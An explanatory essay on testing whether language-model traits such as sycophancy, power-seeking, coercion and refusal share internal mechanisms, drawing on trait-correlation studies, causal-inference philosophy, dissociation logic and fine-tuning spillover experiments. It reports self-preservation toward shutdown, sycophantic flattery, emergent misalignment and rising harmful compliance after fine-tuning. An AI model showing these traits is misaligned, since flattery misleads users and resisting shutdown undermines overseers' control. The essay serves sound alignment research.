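# How experiments can tell whether two AI traits share a mechanism or only occur together

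## Why does a correlation between two AI traits not show a shared cause?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have traits in the loose sense of tendencies that show over many prompts rather than in a single answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Power-seeking is the tendency to gather influence or resources that a task does not call for. A model that does badly on one such trait tends to do badly on several others, and training for one trait can change related ones. Two traits may depend on the same part of a model, one may cause the other, or the same training may have produced each separately. To find out which, researchers can use test scores across many models and experiments in which they deliberately alter a model and measure which traits change.

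In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios that tempt or push a model into bad behaviour, and scored 37 behaviours from 1 to 5. The goal stability score measures whether a model keeps to its objectives when a user pressures it. The coercive persuasion score measures whether the model avoids pressure tactics of its own, with a high score meaning that it does. These seem like different virtues, and Petrova and Burden put them in different categories, but the two scores correlate at 0.928 across the 24 models, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

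Suppose a developer has a good test of goal stability and a poor one of coercion. If both behaviours depend on one thing inside the model, the developer can pick the version with the most stable goals and expect it to be the least coercive as well. Training for stability should also reduce coercion. But if stability and low coercion occur together only because careful companies train for both, training for stability alone may improve only stability, and the stability test would then no longer indicate how coercive the model is. Petrova and Burden suggest that developers may be able to run fewer tests and that training on one trait may carry over to another. Those are predictions about what happens when someone changes a model, and a correlation between scores from models as released doesn't test them.

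### Some vocabulary

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a text. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of writing, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of example answers or with rewards for good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training, so comparing two checkpoints shows what the training between them changed.

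As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The activations at a given step can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To look for a sycophancy direction, for example, a researcher can average the activations over flattering answers and subtract the average over frank ones. If shifting the activations along that direction makes the model flatter more, the direction has some causal effect on the trait.

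Emergent misalignment is a striking case of traits that move together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as code with security holes. The models then misbehaved across a broad range of subjects unrelated to code.

### The rival explanations

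Two traits share a mechanism when both causally depend on the same component or structure inside a single model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, attributes the various misaligned behaviors seen in emergent misalignment to a change in a latent "character".

Or one trait may drive the other. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play personas that differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models sycophancy rose significantly with the persona's agreeableness, with correlations as high as 0.87. An obliging character may well produce flattery as a by-product, and the dependence would then run one way: a model could stop flattering and stay pleasant. (An agreeable persona may also simply be a partial description of a sycophantic one, in which case the two scores overlap by definition.)

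A third possibility is that the traits have no link inside the model and occur together because developers train for both. Car manufacturers that spend money on better brakes also spend it on better headlights, so the two go together across makes without having a part in common. Similarly, a developer whose fine-tuning data contain examples of honesty and of refusing dangerous requests may install the two traits through separate mechanisms, which is what co-occurrence means here. The research organisation Epoch AI met the same ambiguity in tests of ability, where it found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each ability separately because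 customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI does find a faint second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models score high for carrying out tasks with software tools and low for vision and mathematics. It counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world because the pattern matches what Anthropic chose to work on.

Some correlations come from the choice of models or the scoring method, and general capability is the obvious source of these. A more able model understands an awkward request better, so it can look both more careful and more honest even if the two traits are not linked. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen ability tests into one score per model and compared it with benchmarks that other researchers use to measure safety. The score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, which rates how well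 a chat model's answers suit human preferences.

Two traits can also correlate across models because the models are related. Linguists call this Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages that descend from a common ancestor or borrow from their neighbours are not independent samples, so a test that assumes independence will give misleading results. Language models from the same developer or built from the same base model also resemble each other because of their shared origins. A correlation across two dozen models may therefore reflect differences between only a few model families.

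The marking can also produce a correlation, because a language model usually does it. When *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the marks for correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on a single factor. This may be a halo effect, where a general impression influences marks that should be separate, but good answers may also really be correct, complete and well written. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay marking, and leaves unresolved whether model judges show more halo than trained people. Adding more judges helps less if they have the same bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that models' own descriptions of how responsive they are correlated at 0.53 with ratings by a panel of three LLM judges, but at only 0.18 with human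 ratings of the same models' answers. The difference just reached significance on one uncorrected test, so this evidence is tentative. There is firmer evidence on factual questions, where *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that judges systematically overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

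### How a link arose and how it works now

Two traits can come from the same training and also share a mechanism, since the first is a claim about a model's history and the second about how it works now. Suppose that in the fine-tuning data, flattery and giving way on matters of fact nearly always occur in the same answers. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces error, so it might produce a single internal feature, something like "please this person", if that serves both behaviours more efficiently than two features would. It might also produce two separate mechanisms, and neither the data alone nor a common name for the behaviours is enough to show which it produced. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) concluded from experiments on sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise that "shared behavioral labels do not guarantee shared mechanisms."

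Whether two traits depend on a common component in the finished model, with its weights fixed, is a separate question from whether training on one trait changes the other. Either can be true without the other. If two traits rely on the same component, further training may still separate them by creating a new pathway for one. Two traits with separate components may both shift under fine-tuning, because the training examples contain hints of both or because any fine-tuning disturbs many things at once.

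Hunter and colleagues raised one trait at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other traits in a set of 24, which they call spillover. They raised the trait either with an instruction in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning on 50 example answers. Spillover from the prompt predicted spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. Spillover from fine-tuning a different model on the same trait predicted it better, at 0.71. They did each run only once, and noise in single runs lowers such correlations, so 0.58 somewhat understates the true agreement. Still, how traits change together under a prompt is only a partial guide to how training will change them. When the prompt contained examples of the trait instead of an instruction, the correlation for one chat model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell to 0.16.

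### One factor behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden correlated every pair of 37 behaviours across 24 models. About 95 per cent of the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.54. They then ran a principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. When all behaviours are put on the same scale, each contributes one unit of variance, for a total of 37. The first component accounted for 22.28 units, or 60.2 per cent, and the second for 7.8 per cent. In random tables of the same size, the largest component exceeds 5.34 units only 5 per cent of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests, and describe alignment as a unified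 construct.

The component summarises differences between models, whereas a mechanism is something inside one model, so either can exist without the other. If some part works identically in all 24 models, it adds nothing to the component, even if many behaviours depend on it. Conversely, behaviours with entirely separate mechanisms will load on the component together if some companies train harder than others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge in their limitations that the pattern may come from developers "applying similar training interventions across objectives".

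Capability probably explains part of the correlation between goal stability and coercive persuasion. Over 19 of the models, the general factor correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of benchmark results, so the factor and the index share 52 per cent of their variance. If capability were the only link between the two behaviours, their correlation would equal the product of their separate correlations with capability. The behaviours correlate with the general factor at 0.894 and 0.907, so capability acting through that factor would produce a correlation of roughly (0.894 × 0.72) × (0.907 × 0.72), which is 0.42. The observed correlation is 0.928. Capability therefore probably leaves much of the link unexplained, although benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly and a better measure might explain more.

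The remaining correlation may not come from a shared mechanism either. The 24 models come from nine developers, and models from the same developer tend to score alike. Three Anthropic models and two OpenAI models hold the top five places, and Mistral's three models hold the bottom three. Proprietary models average 4.05 and open ones 3.41, which Petrova and Burden attribute to heavier investment in alignment training at the large laboratories. Because of this clustering, the effective number of independent cases is closer to nine than to 24, and a difference in effort between companies would be enough to raise most of the 37 scores together.

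The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is a smaller but real concern. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human scores on 50 scenarios, and judges from OpenAI and Google ranked some 450 transcripts in broadly the same order. Each scenario tests one behaviour, so the judge's impression of one transcript cannot directly affect its score for another. However, a preference for a certain writing style could still raise every score of the models that write that way. The judge and humans also agreed far more on verdicts than on reasons. When both had to name the specific faults in a response, their overlap was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

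Self-preservation, which concerns how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown or modification, seems to go against the other behaviours, with a loading of −0.113 on the general factor. Petrova and Burden suggest that it is in tension with alignment in general and may need separate treatment, but the loading is too small to support this. The most negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behaviour is −0.26, and with 24 models the 95 per cent interval around such a value runs from about −0.60 to +0.16. The sign is also in doubt. The rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are slightly *more* self-preserving, whereas Petrova and Burden write that they are less so. The safest reading is that this score has no detectable relation to the others.

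### A shared mechanism for refusal?

Petrova and Burden claim only a "construct", but Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They sent 3,150 harmful requests, covering 18 kinds of harm in 10 languages, to 61 model configurations ten times each, and recorded whether each response was safe. In a factor analysis of the results, the first eigenvalue (the variance that the largest factor accounts for) was 7.37 times the second. From this they infer that models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism" rather than learning a separate safety circuit for each topic.

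The data support quite well the more modest claim that a configuration that refuses requests about one kind of harm generally refuses requests about the others. Once the common dimension is removed, little structure remains among requests about the same kind of harm. The marking also appears reliable, since two human evaluators agreed with the judge, GPT-5.2, on 93 to 97 per cent of a sample of 300 responses. Zhang and colleagues wanted to decide whether one safety score per model was enough or whether each type of harm needed its own, and this is the right analysis for that purpose. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio fell to 3.31, close to their cut-off of 3, and they call that result borderline.

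Inferring a mechanism from this result is open to the objection about variation between models, and the sample strengthens that objection. The 61 configurations are 16 models from five developers, most of them run at four settings of the parameters that control randomness in sampling. On the study's scale of safety robustness, settings of the same model differ by only 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar failure rates. Repeating near-identical rows does not by itself enlarge the first eigenvalue, but it makes an estimate from 16 cases look as reliable as one from 61. Contreras addressed the same problem by weighting repeated runs so that each model counted once, and by refitting the factors with each developer's models left out in turn. Most factors survived, but the one for verbosity changed markedly without OpenAI's four models. Zhang and colleagues refitted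 their statistical model on the 16 models alone, and the safety rankings held, but they did not repeat the factor analysis in that check.

xAI's Grok family also stands far from the others, with harmful requests succeeding in 5.3 to 28.1 per cent of cases against its configurations, compared with 2.3 to 11.8 per cent against other developers'. If every model had a separate circuit for each of the 18 kinds of harm, and xAI had trained all 18 more lightly in some of its models, refusal rates for weapons, fraud and self-harm would still rise and fall together across the 61 configurations, and the factor analysis would return one dominant factor. Hunter and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by running factor analysis on models they trained for one trait at a time.

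Zhang and colleagues measured only refusals, so even a proven common mechanism for refusing different topics would not connect refusal with traits such as honesty or power-seeking. They did not examine activations, but as independent support they cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from inside models, and the finding may well hold for the models behind these 61 configurations. The factor analysis adds little to it, since we would expect one dominant factor whether refusals share a mechanism or have 18 separate ones. To tell which is true, someone has to disturb a model and see whether refusals of different harms fail together or whether each can fail without the other, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation.

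## What pattern of results would tell the explanations apart?

An experimenter needs a rule for inferring a cause from a correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed one in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó quotes the short version in *The Common Cause Principle*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common ...". In Reichenbach's example, both lamps in a room go out at once. Two bulbs rarely burn out at the same moment, so we look for a blown fuse.

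The full principle covers any two events that happen together more often than chance would predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), either one causes the other or something earlier causes both. A common cause must also "screen off" its effects from each other, meaning that once we know whether the cause occurred, learning whether one effect occurred tells us nothing more about the other.

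Reichenbach illustrated this with two lead actors who eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. On nights with bad food, both are ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those nights.

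Two quantities can correlate without sharing a cause if both rise over time. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate, but nobody thinks they share a cause. Two trait scores that both rise gradually from one release of a language model to the next would correlate in the same way.

Even where the principle holds, it doesn't distinguish a shared mechanism from co-occurrence, because a component that produces both traits and a fine-tuning run that installed them separately would each count as a common cause. Similarly, two lamps that always come on together may share one switch, or they may have separate switches that their owner turns on at dusk.

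Screening off doesn't establish a common cause either. Suppose flattery and giving way on matters of fact are no longer correlated once a researcher controls for a component's activity. The component may cause both, but flattery could also cause the giving way through the component, or the giving way could cause flattery through it. All three arrangements predict the same pattern of correlations.

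### Setting a variable instead of observing it

One can find out how the lamps are wired by flipping a switch. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this idea. In his account, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, explains "the right way" with a barometer. A drop in air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer depends on the air pressure, and a storm is no more likely than before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two cases by writing P(storm | low reading) for the first and P(storm | do(low reading)) for the second, where "do" means that someone set the reading.

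Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention on X that is meant to test whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone determines X, so that the usual causes of X lose their influence.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that brings the intervention about affects Y by such a route.
- Other causes of Y keep the values they had, except any that lie on the path from X to Y.

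A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, because being treated may help patients recover even if the drug does nothing. Fine-tuning can break it too. Training a model on frank answers may make it franker, but if those answers are also curt, the training can reduce the model's warmth even if frankness has no effect on warmth.

Interventions can also be "soft", meaning they add to a variable and leave its usual causes in place. For example, researchers can give people random sums of money while they keep their other income. Steering, which adds a direction to a language model's activations, is also soft. Ablation, which removes a direction, is closer to Woodward's "hard" kind because it fixes the activations along that direction at zero, whatever the model would have computed.

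### Three structures with the same correlation

In this invented example, each model in a large family of language models has a score A for flattery and a score B for giving way on facts. All quantities are deviations from the family's average. The table shows three structures that could connect the scores, with arrows pointing from cause to effect.

| Structure | Causal graph | Equations |
|---|---|---|
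| Shared mechanism | A ← z → B | A = z + e1, B = z + e2 |
| Co-occurrence | A ← m1 ← training → m2 → B | A = m1 + e1, B = m2 + e2, where training sets m1 = m2 |
| Causal chain | A → B | B = 0.5A + e |

In the shared structure, z is the strength of one internal component that feeds both traits, while e1 and e2 each stand for everything that affects only one trait. In the co-occurring structure, m1 and m2 are separate components that have equal strength in every model because each developer trained both equally hard. All of these terms have a variance of 1, and they are independent apart from the link between m1 and m2. In the chain, A has a variance of 1, and e is independent of A and has a variance of 0.75.

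A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the shared structure, each score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance is the variance of z, which is 1, so the correlation is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. The calculation is the same for the co-occurring structure, because m1 and m2 always have the same value. In the chain, B has a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 = 1 and a covariance with A of 0.5, so the correlation is again 0.5.

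The best straight-line prediction is also the same in all three structures. If a model has a flattery score of 2, its expected score for giving way on facts is 1. If the experimenter instead *sets* flattery to 2, the expected score for giving way is 0 in the shared and co-occurring structures and 1 in the chain. When a high flattery score is only observed, z or m1 is probably high, but a score the experimenter has set is no evidence about either.

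The next table gives the average change in each trait when an experimenter raises one quantity by 1. For the last row, we assume that more of the original training raises z by 1, or m1 and m2 by 1 each, or A by 1.

| Raised by 1 | Shared mechanism | Co-occurrence | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | A +1, B +1 | (no such part) | (no such part) |
| m1 | (no such part) | A +1, B 0 | (no such part) |
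| m2 | (no such part) | A 0, B +1 | (no such part) |
| An influence on A other than z or m1 | A +1, B 0 | A +1, B 0 | A +1, B +0.5 |
| A itself | A +1, B 0 | A +1, B 0 | A +1, B +0.5 |
| B itself | A 0, B +1 | A 0, B +1 | A 0, B +1 |
| The original training | A +1, B +1 | A +1, B +1 | A +1, B +0.5 |

Repeating the original training moves both traits equally in the shared and the co-occurring structures, so it can't tell these structures apart. Setting the value of A identifies the chain but doesn't separate the other two. To separate them, the experimenter has to intervene on z or m1, and the parts of a real language model aren't labeled that way.

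### Where the perturbation lands

Suppose a researcher finds a component that changes flattery but has no effect on giving way on facts. The component may be flattery's own mechanism (m1), in which case the traits have separate mechanisms. It may instead be part of a later step that only flattery uses (e1), in which case a shared mechanism (z) could still be feeding both traits. Disabling that later step could remove flattery completely without affecting z, so even a large effect on flattery wouldn't show that the mechanisms are separate. The researcher would also need to know whether the component belongs to m1 or e1.

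The researcher can also fix the component at the same value in every model of the family and recalculate the correlation between the traits. If the component is m1, the correlation falls from 0.5 to zero, because m1 linked A to B. If it is e1, the correlation rises to 1 / √2, or about 0.71, because the researcher has removed noise from A and left the link in place. This test requires a family of models in which the researcher can find the same component every time, such as several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fixing a relay that only carries the signal from z to A would also bring the correlation to zero, so the researcher also has to find out what sets the component's value while the model is running.

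A null result can have other causes. One component may affect a trait by two routes that cancel out. For example, it may encourage flattery directly but also make the model more cautious, which discourages flattery. A backup may also take over when a component is removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of genes that stays inactive until another set fails, and then produces the same feature. Knocking out the first set alone changes nothing, even though it was producing the feature. A geneticist can expose this by holding the backup inactive and then varying the main set. Researchers can do the equivalent in a language model by removing components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of candidates.

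Raising flattery may change giving way on facts even though raising giving way does not change flattery. A chain from flattery to giving way would produce this asymmetry, but so would the shared structure if the researcher raised flattery through z and giving way through e2. The researcher can tell them apart by repeating the perturbation that moved both traits while holding flattery fixed. Giving way on facts will then stay the same in a chain, because flattery was the only route to it, but will still rise by 1 in the shared structure, because z affects it directly.

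A perturbation that changes both traits is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism if it changes everything else. Scrambling a tenth of a model's weights will probably affect arithmetic, spelling, flattery and giving way on facts, but this doesn't show that any particular pair of them shares a mechanism. The experimenter therefore needs to measure some traits that should not change, and to compare the perturbation with a control of the same size that doesn't involve the supposed cause. For a direction in activation space, the control could be a random direction of equal length.

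### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists face these problems too when they try to work out how the healthy mind is organised from what people lose after brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs the first ability and spares the second, while another kind does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs comprehension. Neuropsychologists infer from this that the two areas work more or less independently.

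A single dissociation is not enough for that inference, because one task may be harder than the other. Shallice analysed this problem in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, and his *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (2011) lists differences in resources among the artefacts that can mislead researchers who study single patients. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example of the many people who can walk normally but can hardly run, because running demands more of the same heart, lungs and muscles.

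The same could happen with refusal in a language model. Suppose one component produces all refusals, and the model needs it at 80 per cent of full strength to refuse a disguised request but only at 40 per cent to refuse a blatant one. If a researcher weakens the component to 50 per cent, the model will answer disguised requests and still refuse blatant ones. This result looks like evidence for two mechanisms, even though the same component produces both kinds of refusal.

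In this example no setting of the component produces the opposite result, because a strength that is enough for the disguised request is always enough for the blatant one. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose two scores depend on a single process and neither ever falls when that process gets stronger. If the first score is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, the process must be weaker in condition 1. But if the second score is higher in condition 1, the process must be stronger there. The process can't be both weaker and stronger in the same condition, so a double dissociation rules out any theory of this kind.

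The proof assumes that both scores rise with the process. This assumption can fail if, for example, a component that makes a model eager to please increases flattery but reduces honest criticism. It can also fail under very strong steering, because a trait's score may rise with steering strength and then collapse when the model stops producing coherent text.

The proof also shows only that a single process can't be the whole explanation of both scores. In the invented example, raising e1 moves only A and raising e2 moves only B, which is a perfect double dissociation, yet both traits depend on z. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that each trait has some mechanism of its own, but it doesn't show how much the two share. Partial sharing seems likely in language models, where any two traits must at least draw on the same processing of the prompt.

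Critics within neuropsychology object that double dissociation assumes what it is supposed to discover, that the mind consists of separable modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* calls this a classical and heavily criticised presupposition of the method. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced a double dissociation between memory for words and memory for spatial layouts, which psychologists have long taken as evidence of separate stores, using a memory model with no dedicated verbal or spatial module. In the simulation, the dissociation arose mainly because the tasks involved material with different features.

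A double dissociation can reflect a difference between the subjects tested rather than between the traits. If every test of flattery is about poetry and every test of giving way on facts is about medicine, a perturbation that damages the model's grasp of poetry may change only the flattery score, and one that damages its grasp of medicine may change only the other. An experimenter can guard against this by testing both traits on the same subjects, in the same format and at similar difficulty. This is a serious concern for attempts to separate types of sycophancy inside a model, because the prompts for each type tend to differ.

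*Systemic neuropsychology* adds that a damaged brain may reorganise itself to compensate, so a patient's lost abilities don't correspond exactly to the damaged part. This matters less for a language model with fixed weights, which can't relearn anything between the damage and the test, but it does matter when researchers fine-tune a model before testing it.

*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends the method with the case of JB, a patient who had a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech. It concludes that this kind of memory has its own place in the brain, which would have been hard to establish from healthy people alone. It also allows that this may be true of only some mental operations. That seems a reasonable guide for language models, in which some traits may be fairly self-contained and others not. A double dissociation makes separate mechanisms more likely,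 especially when the experimenter has controlled for differences in difficulty and subject matter.

### A test on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check such inferences, because nobody knows the right answer for the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the field's standard methods to a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3510 transistors, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

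Removing any one of 1565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped one or two games, and some of these were necessary for one game only. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading", because a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would usually suggest that each game has its own machinery. They also doubt that the pattern would generalise to other games.

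The replies mostly concern what to conclude from this. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that neuroscientists at an early presentation were split, and some told Jonas they had had the same idea years before. In a response quoted by the website noigroup, Steve Fleming pointed out that psychology students already learn not to infer a part's function from what goes wrong without it. If removing a part makes a radio whistle, the part's purpose wasn't necessarily to prevent whistling. Fleming's reply defends careful neuroscientists, but it concedes that the inference is unreliable.

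Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that one could describe a computer chip by testing it module by module instead of transistor by transistor. But we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. Researchers who study language models have much the same problem. They can read and change every weight, but the weights don't come grouped into components with known functions.

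Another response, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), uses the study to discuss whether one can infer the processes behind behaviour from the processors that carry them out. It compares the processes to software and the processors to hardware. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are different programs that run on the same transistors. If traits in a language model are more like programs than transistors, two traits could differ greatly while using almost all the same parts. An experimenter would then learn more from disturbing patterns of activity than from deleting individual parts.

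A game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording write that the removals could have been more meaningful if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. This kind of control is easier with a language model than with a brain or an old games console. A researcher can write thousands of prompts that differ only in whether they invite flattery, run them all on the same weights, and undo any damage afterwards.

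They also wanted to know how the chip works, which is a more ambitious aim than finding out whether two traits share a mechanism. A list of necessary parts is far from enough to explain that. The removals did correctly show that the games depend on common parts, since all three need the same 1560 transistors. But the same is true of almost any pair of programs on the chip, so it doesn't explain how these three games resemble each other. Similarly, flattery and power-seeking both depend on whatever lets a language model read English. To explain why two traits go together, a shared component has to matter for both of them and much less for traits that don't vary with them.

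## What happens to other traits when a model is trained on one?

If a model seeks power more often after a researcher trains it to flatter, the training may simply have changed almost every trait. To check, the researcher can train on many traits in turn and measure all of them each time. The results fit in a spillover matrix, a table with a row for each trait raised by training and a column for each trait measured.

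### How to build a spillover matrix

The researcher first scores the unaltered model on every trait to get a baseline. They then raise trait A in a fresh copy, score every trait again and subtract the baseline. The differences form the row for A in a matrix. If A is a tendency to claim sentience, one cell shows how much that tendency rose, and the others show the spillover onto traits such as self-preservation and sycophancy. The researcher repeats this with a new copy of the model for each remaining trait. With the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues chose, a matrix has 576 cells. The 24 on the diagonal show whether each trait moved when targeted, and the other 552 show spillover.

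Each trait has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, discards answers that give no evidence about the trait and marks the rest from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert each mark s into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

A spillover of +1 means that a trait's average log-odds over the test questions rose by one standard deviation. The trait's standard deviation is calculated from individual answers by the original model and its altered copies.

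Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise in score from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90 to 100 adds 3.15. This keeps changes visible in traits that start near the top or bottom, but it also magnifies small differences in how the judge marks near those ends. A score of 2 instead of 0 raises the log-odds by 1.63, as much as a rise from 50 to 84.

Overlapping tests would also create false spillover. A question about whether a model would take control of its own servers could measure both power-seeking and self-preservation, so training on either trait might raise both scores. Hunter and colleagues therefore scored every reference answer on every other trait. They removed questions that overlapped too much with more than one unintended trait and used a model to rewrite or replace them. A question that overlaps with only one other trait can still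 pass this filter. This is a weakness because each cell compares just one pair of traits.

They raised traits in four ways:

- A system prompt instructs the model to show the trait.
- Few-shot prompting puts eight example answers before the question.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce 50 example answers.
- Reinforcement learning, in a variant called GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each training question and makes the answers that the judge marks highly more likely.

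The models were the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the larger chat model Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The study did not apply every method to every model, so it has ten matrices, built from 240 runs.

Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs in which the target trait rose by less than 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning failed to make either chat model more agreeable or more caring towards users or animals, perhaps because chat models already score high on these traits. The matrices from supervised fine-tuning therefore can't show how training a chat model for kindness affects its other traits.

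### Which traits moved together

Other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio 0.27), and they tended to move more when the target trait did. Both patterns held for every method and both model families.

Some effects were much larger. Fine-tuning the models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by an average of 1.10 across the three models, the largest rise in a concerning trait from training on a trait that looked harmless. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and made the models less agreeable. Training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2.

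The meanings of the traits only modestly predicted these results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the definitions, questions and marking rubrics and forecast the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, but its best forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the measured spillover. A forecast based on correlations between similar traits in people did about as well, but it predicted the opposite of what cooperation training did. The table compares these and other forecasts, some of which were available for only two of the three models.

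| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt in the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on all other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning aimed at no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
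| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The last row tests whether spillover is symmetric. If training on either of two traits strengthened one component that feeds both, training on each should raise the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training in one direction poorly predicted the effect in the other. For example, fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Prediction was much better for reinforcement learning, at 0.56. Either a causal chain or a shared component could produce the asymmetry seen in fine-tuning.

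### Drift and neutral training

Some changes occur no matter which trait a model is trained on. Hunter and colleagues call these changes drift, and estimate a trait's drift by averaging the spillover onto it from training on each of the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning lowered care for the user by 0.99 on average, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and raised claims of sentience by 0.72. A researcher who trained this model only for risk-taking and saw care for the user fall by 1 might report a link between those two traits, even though care for the user fell about as much in the average run. Drift alone predicts spillover as well as a system prompt does, as the table shows.

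This makes the cooperation result less striking. The rise of 0.84 in harmful compliance is an average over three models, and in one of them the average run already produced a rise of 0.56. The self-preservation result may have a similar problem, since harmless-looking training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait. Part of the 1.10 rise in self-preservation after training to claim sentience may therefore have little to do with sentience.

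Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of each model on data in the same format that was not meant to bring out any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this training lowered care for the user by 0.34 and raised harmful compliance and claims of sentience by 0.15 each. Across all traits and models, these shifts correlated with drift at 0.46, but in Qwen3.5-9B they were much smaller.

The amount of spillover left to explain depends on whether a researcher subtracts drift or the effect of neutral training. Subtracting drift may correct too much, because an average over runs on narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking could include real effects of those traits on care for the user. Subtracting the effect of neutral training avoids this but may correct too little, because neutral answers probably change the model less than answers written to display a trait. An effect that remains whichever correction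 is used is a better candidate for a specific link.

Qwen3.5-9B's traits mostly drifted towards those of its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models. The correlation was 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. One explanation they give is that further fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the base model into a chat model. If so, refusal of harmful requests and care for the user may have weakened together in Qwen3.5-9B only because the same training had produced both.

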